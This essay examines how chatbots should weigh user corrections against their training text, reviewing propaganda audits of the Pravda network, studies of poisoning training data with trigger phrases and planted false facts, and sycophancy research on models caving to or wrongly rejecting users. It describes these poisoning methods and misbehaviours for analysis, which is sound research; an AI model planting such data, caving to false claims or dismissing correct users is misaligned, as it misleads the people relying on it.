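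Training on planted pages changes a model's parameters, so the false claim becomes more probable in every later conversation. A search only adds pages to the text before the answer, so it changes $P(a \mid q, d)$, where $d$ is the retrieved text, but not $P(a \mid q)$. Planted pages can reach a model faster through search, because a search engine can return a page soon after someone publishes it, but the effect ends when the engine stops returning that page.

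A model that trusts its own confident answers can reject false claims in search results, as the probability correction in *ClashEval* often did with altered documents. But if the model learned a false claim in training, the same policy makes it reject an accurate page that a user or a search supplies. The policy also doesn't help with very recent events, which propagandists often write about, because the model has no answer of its own.

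### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as ordinary news outlets. It aims to influence chatbots rather than sway people directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, count nearly 300 active sites, which in 2025 published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims, an average of about 55,000 articles per claim. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training an open model, puts the 2024 total at 3.6 million articles.

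Marchl and her co-authors work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeated each prompt in two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, a much smaller share than NewsGuard reported, and Gemini gave about two-thirds of those. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers, but only four of these used them to support a falsehood.

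Nearly all of the 34 answers came from prompts about narrow details that mainstream outlets had not covered, so Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects with few reliable sources. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

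The criticism of NewsGuard's method seems fair. A third of the prompts in its 2026 audit of Claude imitate a propagandist who wants help spreading a claim, which isn't how most people use a chatbot. The argument that manipulation isn't the cause is weaker. Alyukov and colleagues reason that a successful campaign would produce citations for all kinds of prompts, but a flood of articles should work best where few reliable pages compete with it. Citations confined to obscure details would therefore be expected with or without a campaign, and the study acknowledges that someone can create a data void on purpose. Its finding that users rarely encounter these claims unless they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject is more secure.

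Results from 2026 mostly fall between these two figures, though the claims and chatbots differ. In late April, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to typical users and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. Its average over seven earlier audits was 4%. If the rate were still 4%, the chance of three or more such answers in 20 would be about 4%. The increase may therefore be real, but three answers are too few to show how large it is. In one of the three, Claude falsely confirmed that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years.

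In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), Lin and Blachez tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated the falsehoods in 24% of answers to typical users in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference largely to the sources available in each language. In the most recent test, run in mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

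These audits mainly test the effect of false claims in search results. The chatbots could search the web, and many of the claims in the 2026 audits were probably too new to be in the models' training text. So the audits provide little evidence about whether the Pravda network has changed any model's parameters. They also don't report what happened when a user objected to a false answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, usually gets a better answer by asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources. If his experience is typical, a rule that kept the first answer would prevent an easy correction.

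Blocking the Pravda network's websites helps only partly. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting those sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

### Repetition against credibility

A chatbot that finds conflicting pages has to decide which to trust, and *Whose Facts Win?* shows how much repetition can interfere with that decision. It tested 13 open models on conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, so nothing the models had learned in training favoured either side. When each side had one source, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users, which is a sensible order for most factual questions.

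But all 13 models preferred a social media claim that appeared in two tables to a government claim that appeared in one. The shift toward the social media claim averaged 34 percentage points when the two tables cited different users and 30 points when they cited the same user. When a single table cited both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government claim. The models evidently responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources, though a reader should do nearly the opposite.

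Developers can reduce the effect of repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated, and told it to consider credibility. For conflicts between government and social media sources, this cut the effect from 33 points to 7. In the experiment, the model had to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. A real chatbot often has some knowledge of the subject and can compare the sources before it answers, so it is unclear how well this works outside the experiment.

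### Planted documents and narrow behaviours

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting 250 documents in the training text was enough to alter models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but planting 100 was not. The number needed did not grow with model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

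These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, not to change their answers about any fact. Ordinary text presumably contains little about such a phrase, so the planted documents had almost nothing to compete with, while a false claim about the Moon landings would face a vast amount of accurate text. The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to answers about well-known facts. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

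Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They then measured how often a model assigned the higher probability to text favouring the chosen company. A 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 71.5% of the time when planted text made up 0.1% of its training text, and 52.5% of the time without planted text. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had disappeared. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect.

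This is reassuring about larger models, but even the largest one tested was tiny by commercial standards. Later training may also remove a mild preference between companies more easily than a false answer to a factual question.

### False facts

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) further trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false fact. When asked directly, the models then ranked the false capital above the true one 95.8 to 100% of the time. A model that relied on this ranking to judge users' claims would nearly always reject a user's correct claim that the capital is Paris.

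The experiment shows the effect of concentrated training on false statements, but not how easily an outsider could produce it. The false statements replaced true ones during a short period of extra training, whereas a propagandist's pages would be scattered through an enormous amount of other text. *Layer of Truth* (2025), another study of factual beliefs, also uses high concentrations, with false versions making up 10% to 100% of the examples.

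The models had not entirely lost the true answers. Tian and Rizoiu also asked them yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and had a fixed program work out the capital from seven such answers. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the false capital first in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but the program, using the model's yes-or-no answers, arrived at the true capital 88.4% of the time and the false one only 2.8%. A developer might therefore detect some planted facts by asking about them indirectly, even though the probability of the direct answer would not reveal them.

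Removing the false text afterwards was not enough to repair the damage. In one experiment, a Qwen model gave a false capital for 121 of 165 prompts, and further training on other subjects raised that to 146. Training on true statements restored the direct answers. But where false statements had earlier replaced the true ones, the model then found the right capital only 10.8% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 88.4% for models that received the same correction without the false training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, so the severe damage may occur only when a model is trained on the falsehood without the truth.

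A model can also repeat a planted story but leave out one of its details. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges over allegedly deliberate fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text, but only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. A developer who checked only the probability of "183" would miss most of the false accounts.

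### State media in ordinary training text

A government that controls its press can influence models without trying to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection contained text matching Chinese state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, Llama 2 13B gave answers to Chinese prompts that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

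Commercial models show a similar pattern. In a blind comparison, nine annotators rated the Chinese answer to a political question more favourable to China than the English answer 75.3% of the time. This measures how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false. Chinese text might also differ from English text for other reasons, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

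The developers of TildeOpen removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training text. Excluding those sites doesn't remove copies of their text published elsewhere, and only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites.

### The price of a false majority

The number of pages someone must plant to make a false claim probable depends largely on how much accurate text exists on the subject. Suppose every page counts equally and a model gives the false claim a probability equal to its share of the pages. The table shows how many planted pages the claim would need to reach each probability.

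| Accurate pages on the subject | Planted pages for 0.5 | Planted pages for 0.9 | Planted pages for 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | about 320 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | about 32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | about 32,000,000 |

With 55,000 articles per claim, the Pravda network would push a false claim's probability above 0.97 if there were a thousand accurate pages, but only to about 0.05 if there were a million. Real campaigns would need more pages than this, because developers delete duplicates, favour sources they trust and train their models further. Still, a threshold of 0.9 offers the least protection on obscure subjects, where the Arizona models also accepted more false statements in conversation.

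Graf and colleagues warn that planted text could saturate small languages more easily than large ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media supplies up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur.

An invented event may be even easier to plant. Nobody has reason to deny that Human Rights Watch published a report until someone claims it did, so at first every page about the invented report is false. Fact-checkers can then publish corrections. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training text.

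## Corrections from users who are right

Suppose the pharmacist is right, and the correct dose is half the model's figure. The model has only her message to go on.

### A title and a reason

Her message contains a credential and a reason. The credential is weak evidence because anyone can type it. Suppose, using invented figures, that real pharmacists raise this objection to 10% of wrong doses and 0.2% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. People who falsely claim the title raise it to 2% of doses, right or wrong. If half of the people who claim the title are pharmacists, the group objects to 6% of wrong doses and 1.1% of right ones, and the ratio drops to about 5.5. If only one in ten is a pharmacist, the ratio is about 1.5. The ratio drops this much because real pharmacists so rarely object to a correct dose that impostors make nearly all of the mistaken objections.

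The reason is worth more, because the model can examine it without trusting her. She says the figure is for healthy kidneys. The model can reread the question, which mentions kidney disease, and check whether its answer took that into account. If it didn't, she has demonstrated an error, and the objection would be just as good from an anonymous user with no medical training. She might add that the kidneys remove this drug, so in her patient it stays in the blood longer and builds up. The model can compare this mechanism with what it has learned about the drug. The mechanism supports a lower dose but not exactly half, so she needs a source for that figure. If she names the page of the official prescribing information, a model with a search tool can look it up.

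When a user cites a source that the model can't open, the citation is only another claim by the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models often fail to distinguish between a source they have consulted and one a user describes. They took questions that four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, could answer correctly, added a wrong answer to the prompt, and varied its supposed source. A wrong answer was particularly persuasive when it came from a lookup tool that the model itself had called, but it swayed most of the models nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned it.

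### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, the number of other experts on each side, the judgement of people qualified to assess the two experts (which includes degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records. In a dispute with a user, a model is both one of the parties and the judge, so the list doesn't fit perfectly, but it shows what a model can check.

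A model can nearly always assess the user's argument. Goldman's layperson often can't follow the technical points and has to go by how well each expert answers the other's objections. A model has learned a good deal of pharmacology and can judge the points directly, although the experiments with written rebuttals showed that it can also accept reasoning that only looks sound. Counting the experts who agree helps only if they reached their views independently, which a model can seldom establish.

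A model can't check a user's licence, but a hospital that runs its own chatbot can verify its staff through their logins, so a user's professional title should count for a lot there. Users' interests are mostly hidden too, but a user who disputes a safety warning and then recommends a product has revealed one.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when the astronomer predicted. A chatbot usually has no access to a stranger's track record, but it could ask the pharmacist which measure of kidney function her figure assumes, and she could answer at once. Someone pretending to be a pharmacist could get the answer from a second chatbot, so the question would mainly catch pretenders who hadn't prepared.

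### How models weigh titles and evidence

Models respond strongly to claimed credentials that they can't check. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters answered medical licensing questions after a hint that always suggested the same wrong answer but was attributed to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's hint lowered accuracy most in all three models. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar gradient in several subjects, and models could also become more confident in an error that an expert had endorsed. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), which included a larger commercial model, GPT-5.4, a claim of expertise did not raise the general tendency to yield but did change how yielding varied with the model's own uncertainty.

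It is reasonable to give professional titles some weight, because real physicians know more than first-year students. In *Who Endorsed It?*, an expert's endorsement also raised accuracy when the endorsed answer was right. An experiment that attaches titles only to wrong answers shows how much an impostor can mislead a model, but it can't establish that models trust titles too much on average.

Language models can give evidence less weight when a user supplies it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a helpful passage after a wrong answer. On average, the models corrected 54 to 64% of their wrong answers when the passage came as a "reference note" and 40 to 56% when the same passage followed the words "I think".

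It is reasonable to give a user's correction somewhat less weight than a reference note, since the note suggests an outside source and "I think" does not. This is harder to defend on maths problems, where the passage was a worked solution that a model can check whoever wrote it. Gemma-3-4B corrected 76% of its wrong answers after the reference note, but 52% after the same working in a user's voice. So the models in these studies, most of them small, probably gave too much weight to the part of the pharmacist's message that anyone can type and too little to the part they could have checked.

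Alnasser and colleagues found a related pattern in the replies they collected. When users disputed advice by objecting that the model wasn't qualified to give it, the share of unchanged claims fell by 6.7 percentage points, the largest drop for any objection. This is odd, since the objection didn't make the model any less qualified. Objections to the grounds for the advice, such as "That's baseless", raised the share by 9.4 points, which may be sensible because a model that has grounds can state them and keep its advice.

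### What firmness costs users who are right

Ma and colleagues also trained their models to keep correct answers under pressure. The training reduced caving in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model less likely to correct itself when shown evidence, in at least one of the two wordings. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking test, where its cave rate fell by 33 points and its correction rate after a user's evidence fell by 49. On questions about obscure people and things, the same model caved 42 points less often and corrected itself 11 points more often after a user's evidence, so training a model to resist pressure does not always make it less likely to correct itself. Training for resistance and correction together helped, but the two still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations.

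Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, looked for the same side effect in a different method. He recorded the internal activations of Llama-3-8B when it agreed with users and when it disagreed, and calculated the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference while the model generates a reply pushes it towards disagreement, much like the vector Lee used to stop the model from caving. Researchers usually judge such a method by whether the model agrees less with users' opinions. Buchan tested both sides of 25 topics, so that one user said the Earth was flat and another said it was round, or one preferred cats and another dogs. This shows whether the method only stops the model from flattering users by agreeing with both sides, or also makes it worse by stopping it from agreeing that the Earth is round.

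On the seven topics where the model had originally agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. But the model also agreed 20% less often with correct statements about settled facts, including the statement that the Moon landings were real. A test that used only the false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

The wording around the statement made a large difference. In the main experiment, Buchan told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation. Buchan also tried a neutral prompt and instructions to give an honest assessment as an expert.

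| Framing | Agreement on the seven topics, before steering | Change in agreement with correct facts, at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% | down 3% |
| Neutral | 5% | down 30%, from 100% to 70% |
| Expert | 2% | not reported |

Neutral wording alone removed nearly all of the flattery, so the model hardly needed steering there, but steering reduced correct agreement ten times as much as it had in the casual setting. The neutral and casual figures come from ten trials per statement on one small model, so their exact size is uncertain. Buchan's users also stated a fact without correcting an error. His results show that a firmer model may reject a user who is right, but they don't show that it would reject one who explains why.

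Recent commercial models show a similar link between resisting users and resisting good sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. Half of the suggestions corrected a model's mistake, and the other half were wrong answers to questions it had got right, so a model that accepted exactly the correct ones would adopt 50%. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from a user and 27% from a source described as reliable. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 78% and 98%.

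If the averages give both halves equal weight, Opus 5 rejected at least 58% of users' correct suggestions and at least 46% of those from reliable sources. Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a model can't know that a normally reliable source is wrong this time. They also found that instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only users lowered acceptance of answers from both users and reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated.

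Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, tested a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school maths problems. After the model answered, he gave it a figure for how likely the answer was to be right, as an external safety monitor might. The version trained as an assistant reported 25% when he ordered it to. When he only asked how confident it was, it reported 65% on average, and its replies hardly varied with the figures he had supplied (a correlation of 0.036). Cataneo concludes that training models as assistants makes them ignore corrections in ordinary conversation.

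That conclusion goes too far. He set the figures at low, medium and high levels as part of the experiment, so they weren't corrections of real errors. A model asked for its own confidence may also reasonably report its own figure. The version without assistant training didn't always comply either. When he told it to choose the lower of two values, it reported 90% after a figure of 27%. The experiment also didn't test corrections that come with a reason, as the pharmacist's does.

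He also found that, in the version without assistant training, the correlation between token probability and correctness was 0.035 over 2,000 samples, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Where that is true, a rule that keeps probable answers protects wrong answers as much as right ones. It may not be true for other tasks or larger models, because in a multi-step calculation a model can assign high probability to each token after an early mistake, and a model of 3 billion parameters makes many such mistakes.

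### Too attached and too easily swayed

Defenders of firmness reply that even if firm models reject some correct users, present models may go wrong more often by yielding, in which case entrenched error is the smaller danger. They usually cite *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o and other models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told each model that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could set its accuracy at will. By Bayes' theorem, if there are two options and the advice is right 70% of the time, a model should switch when it is less than 70% confident in its answer and otherwise keep it.

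Gemma changed its answer far too easily when its first answer was hidden. The table shows the confidence at which it switched half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence at which it should switch | Confidence at which Gemma switched half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, still overturned many answers that Gemma was fairly sure of. Opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice changed it by almost exactly the right amount, so Gemma overreacted specifically to contradiction.

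Under opposing advice, Gemma switched answers 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when it could not. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even when the advice was blank. This effect apparently depended on the answer being Gemma's own, because it disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

In an ordinary chat, the model sees its earlier answer. When Gemma could see its first answer, the two errors nearly cancelled out, and after opposing advice it was on average about 9 percentage points too confident in that answer. When the answer was hidden, it was 30 points underconfident. Kumaran and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that models overreact to criticism, but not that yielding is the larger error in conversation. Their adviser was also quite unlike a pharmacist, because it was a model that came with a stated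 accuracy and gave no arguments. Their results do help interpret Cataneo's figure, since Gemma's probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 88% of the time.

The 15 models that gave up established climate facts after mild disagreement support the reply better. But the strongest current models yield much less on some tasks. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to a problem about forces in a structure, and a question in which the student insisted it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. On problems they had solved themselves, the commercial models together rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time, with individual rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

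Opus 5 confirmed 90.5% of the correct solutions in that test. It also rejected most of the correct suggestions users made in Shapira's test. Users gave no reasons for those suggestions, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily stubborn. Still, it is doubtful that the firmest models err mostly by yielding.

### How often users who push back are right

Whether yielding or refusing is the more common error depends on how often the user is right, and no study seems to have measured this for factual disputes with chatbots in ordinary use. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It examines how users replied in 868 conversations selected because the assistant had clearly challenged something the user believed. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to July 2025.

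Users pushed back against 19.3% of the challenges that an AI judge considered correct and 23.8% of those it considered incorrect. These rates imply that the assistant was wrong in roughly three in ten of the disputes. The likelihood ratio for real pushback was about 1.2, so an objection alone was almost no evidence that the assistant was wrong. When a different AI model judged a smaller sample, the ratio was about 1.9, which is still weak. Both ratios average over all kinds of objection, including bare insistence, and a specific correction like the pharmacist's could have a much higher ratio.

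The three-in-ten figure is also rough. "Incorrect" often meant that the assistant had refused or objected without good cause, rather than made a factual error. Huang's sample leaves out the most common kind of correction, in which the assistant answers a question and the user says the answer is wrong. The judge was also a language model, trained on much of the same text as the assistant. If a specialist corrected an error that most of that text repeats, the judge would probably have judged the assistant correct. The figure may therefore be too low for the users this section is about.

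Tests of sycophancy often use a model to play the user, which can make pushback look more informative than it is. One GPT-based simulator in Huang's study disputed 49% of the incorrect challenges and 21% of the correct ones. How firmly real users hold a belief depends less on whether it is true.

Suppose users are right in a share $s$ of disputes. When they are right, the model refuses a share $r$ of their corrections, and when they are wrong, it caves at a rate $k$. Wrongly refusing is more common than wrongly caving if $sr > (1-s)k$. The table applies this inequality to the two rates from *TrussTutor-Bench*, with the strong assumption that they can be treated as cave rates in disputes generally.

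| Share of disputes in which the user is right | Refusal rate above which refusing is the more common error, if the model caves 12.4% of the time | The same, if it caves 1.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none: yielding is always more common | 30% |
| 30% | 29% | 4% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% |

If users are right in 5% of disputes, the average commercial model in that test wrongly gives in more often than it wrongly refuses, even if it rejects every sound correction. If users are right in 30% of disputes, a model as firm as Gemini 4 Argon wrongly refuses more often than it wrongly gives in, even if it rejects only one sound correction in 25.

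The share probably also changes as models improve. *ChatBench* (2025) counted conversations in which the AI's last answer was wrong but the user still chose the right one, and found many more with Llama-3.1-8B than with GPT-4o. Part of the reason must be that the weaker model makes more mistakes to correct. But a stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be ones that few users can spot, and sound corrections would then come increasingly from specialists. Even good-faith feedback isn't always useful. In one WildChat sample from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a scoring program that could see the user's feedback preferred an answer written with its help only 44% of the time over one written from scratch. (This measures preference, not truth.)

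The two errors also do different amounts of harm. A user who is right often knows it, so the pharmacist can check her reference book, give the right dose and trust the chatbot less. A user whose false belief the model confirms has no such protection. This is a good argument for leaning towards firmness when the message contains nothing to check. It is weaker for people who are right but unsure, such as a nurse who half remembers that the dose should be lower. If the model confidently repeated the wrong figure, she could dismiss her memory, and the patient would then suffer.

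### Dissenters who turned out to be right

Critics of majority opinion often cite Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued in the early 1980s that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and excess acid, and a model trained on the medical literature of 1984 would have contradicted Marshall and Warren. They won the Nobel Prize for their discovery in 2005.

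Their colleagues had reasons for doubt. In 1954 a gastroenterologist had looked for bacteria in more than a thousand stomach biopsies and found none, probably because his staining method missed them, and many doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for them to live in. In 1984 Marshall and Warren reported that, among 100 patients they examined, all 13 with duodenal ulcers carried the bacterium, as did about half of the others. If ulcers had nothing to do with the bacterium, the chance of finding it in all 13 would have been about $0.5^{13}$, or 1 in 8,000. Coincidence was therefore unlikely, but the ulcers might have made it easier for the bacterium to grow. The same year Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

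The decisive evidence came from a treatment trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988. Ulcers returned within a year in 21% of the patients whose infection had cleared and in 84% of those whose infection had not. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

A sound rule would have adjusted the model's answer as this evidence accumulated. In 1984 a model could still have named acid as the likelier cause while describing the bacterium as a serious hypothesis that a treatment trial could test. If a user had cited the trial in 1989, the model should have told a patient with recurring ulcers to ask about antibiotics, several years before most textbooks recommended them. A threshold of 0.9 on the answer's probability would have produced "acid" in both years, because one trial hardly changes how often each cause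 appears in decades of text.

A model that judged claims by credentials would have doubted Marshall and backed Linus Pauling. Marshall was still a trainee physician when he began this work. At about the same time, Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, was claiming that large doses of vitamin C prolonged the lives of cancer patients. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit from large oral doses.

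The ulcer story doesn't show that dissenters are usually right. People retell it because it ended well, and they forget most of the dissenters who were wrong. In a made-up example, 1,000 competent people reject an established view and 20 of them are right. If people remember all 20 but only 5% of the others, they remember 69 dissenters, 29% of whom were right, compared with 2% of the original 1,000. A model's training text has much the same bias, so it contains many encouraging examples for a user who compares herself with Marshall.

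The stories can also mislead readers about how to recognize a dissenter who is right. Marshall and Warren persisted despite disbelief, but so do most cranks. A feature of a dissenter's case is evidence that the dissenter is right only if it is rarer among dissenters who are wrong, and nobody can learn that by studying only those who were right. Making a testable claim isn't enough either. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but most laboratories that tried to reproduce it soon failed. Marshall and Warren's claim passed such tests. Other groups found the same bacterium in their own patients, and ulcers usually didn't return once it was eliminated.

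Such a rule would still have missed some people who were right. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from the late 1950s, more than twenty years before Marshall and Warren, and the authorities fined him for it. He never ran a controlled trial, and because ulcers often heal and recur without treatment, his patients' recoveries were weak evidence. A careful model would have pointed this out, and it could also have described the trial he needed to run.

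## Minority positions and the effect of one answer given to millions

A treatment trial eventually settled the dispute over ulcers. Many minority positions have not yet been tested decisively, and some never can be. How to interpret a majority view in the training text depends on whether the minority position is a scientific theory, the knowledge of a community that publishes little, or a moral, political or religious view.

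### What a majority in the text shows

The researcher in the minority-theory case defends a scientific theory that competent people hold, that has data behind it, and that further work could confirm or refute. The papers behind the common view are good evidence only to the extent that they rest on independent checks, and many mention the usual cause in passing without having tested the minority theory. Counting papers therefore overstates how thoroughly anyone has ruled that theory out.

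A majority view in the text mostly reflects who writes, and when a community publishes little, the text may hardly mention what its members know. Suppose villagers know which fields in their valley flood, but write down only 2% of what they know. A true claim of theirs then has a 98% chance of being absent from the text, and a claim that someone has just made up is certain to be absent. The claim's absence therefore multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.98, which barely changes them.

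In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asked each of two small models 100 times to list twenty languages. Italian, which about 68 million people speak, appeared 508 times (the models evidently repeated themselves). A sign language appeared once, although about 72 million people use one. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared models' claims about people and events from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local articles significantly more for none. The researchers asked in English, so users who write in the local language might get different answers.

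On moral, political and religious questions, a view isn't correct just because it is common. A model trained on the writing of a society that accepted slavery would have given the defence of slavery a high probability. The jury theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody can check that without a way to identify right answers that doesn't depend on the disputed views. It also assumes that voters judge independently, but people take much of their religion and politics from their families and countries, so their opinions are far from independent. A philosopher who believes in moral facts may treat agreement among people who reasoned separately as some evidence, but counting the pages that express a view doesn't measure that kind of agreement.

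Being in the minority doesn't make a moral view correct either. A model can condemn slavery because the arguments against it are good, and they would be good no matter how many people accepted them. Moral disputes also involve factual questions, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. A model can hold to well-supported answers to those questions while describing the main positions on whether the state may execute anyone.

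### Mill's argument for hearing dissent

John Stuart Mill makes the classic case for protecting unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that suppressing an opinion may suppress the truth, or the part of the truth that the common view lacks. Even if the common view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. He adds that we are entitled to rely on a belief only because everyone has been free to refute it.

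The many pages about the Moon landings make a model's answer about them highly probable, and those pages deserve trust partly because critics had every chance to find a fault. If the model uses the pages as a reason to ignore criticism, it rejects the kind of scrutiny that helped make them trustworthy.

A defender of firmness can reply that Mill opposed silencing people, and a model that disagrees with a user does not silence her, since she can publish her view elsewhere. This is fair, but Mill also feared social pressure that leads people to keep their doubts to themselves, and a source that millions consult could exert some of that pressure. Still, Mill did not ask anyone to treat all views as equals. He thought that in mathematics all the argument is on one side. In natural science, he wanted defenders of the accepted theory to show why a rival, such as the phlogiston theory of burning,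 cannot be true, and a model can do this while keeping its answer.

### Dividing scientific effort

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) also opens with phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston until they hear the result, and then all abandon it. With the evidence so close, anyone directing research would rather have some chemists working on each theory.

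Kitcher makes the point exact for two methods of solving a problem. Let $n$ people work on method $i$, and let the chance that it delivers the answer be

$$p_i(1-e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of success with unlimited effort and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes, for simplicity, that the methods cannot both succeed. With $N$ people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

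$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

With 100 chemists, $k = 0.05$, and chances of 60% and 30%, the formula puts 57 chemists on the better method and 43 on the worse one, which gives the community an 83% chance of an answer. If all 100 chose the better method, the chance would be just under 60%.

The chemists can agree about which method is better and still divide the work. Kitcher considers this distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it, and argues that pursuing the weaker option makes sense once a scientist thinks of herself as part of a community. His example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to prove that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Likewise, a model can tell the researcher that the common explanation of the disease is more likely and still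 help her test her own.

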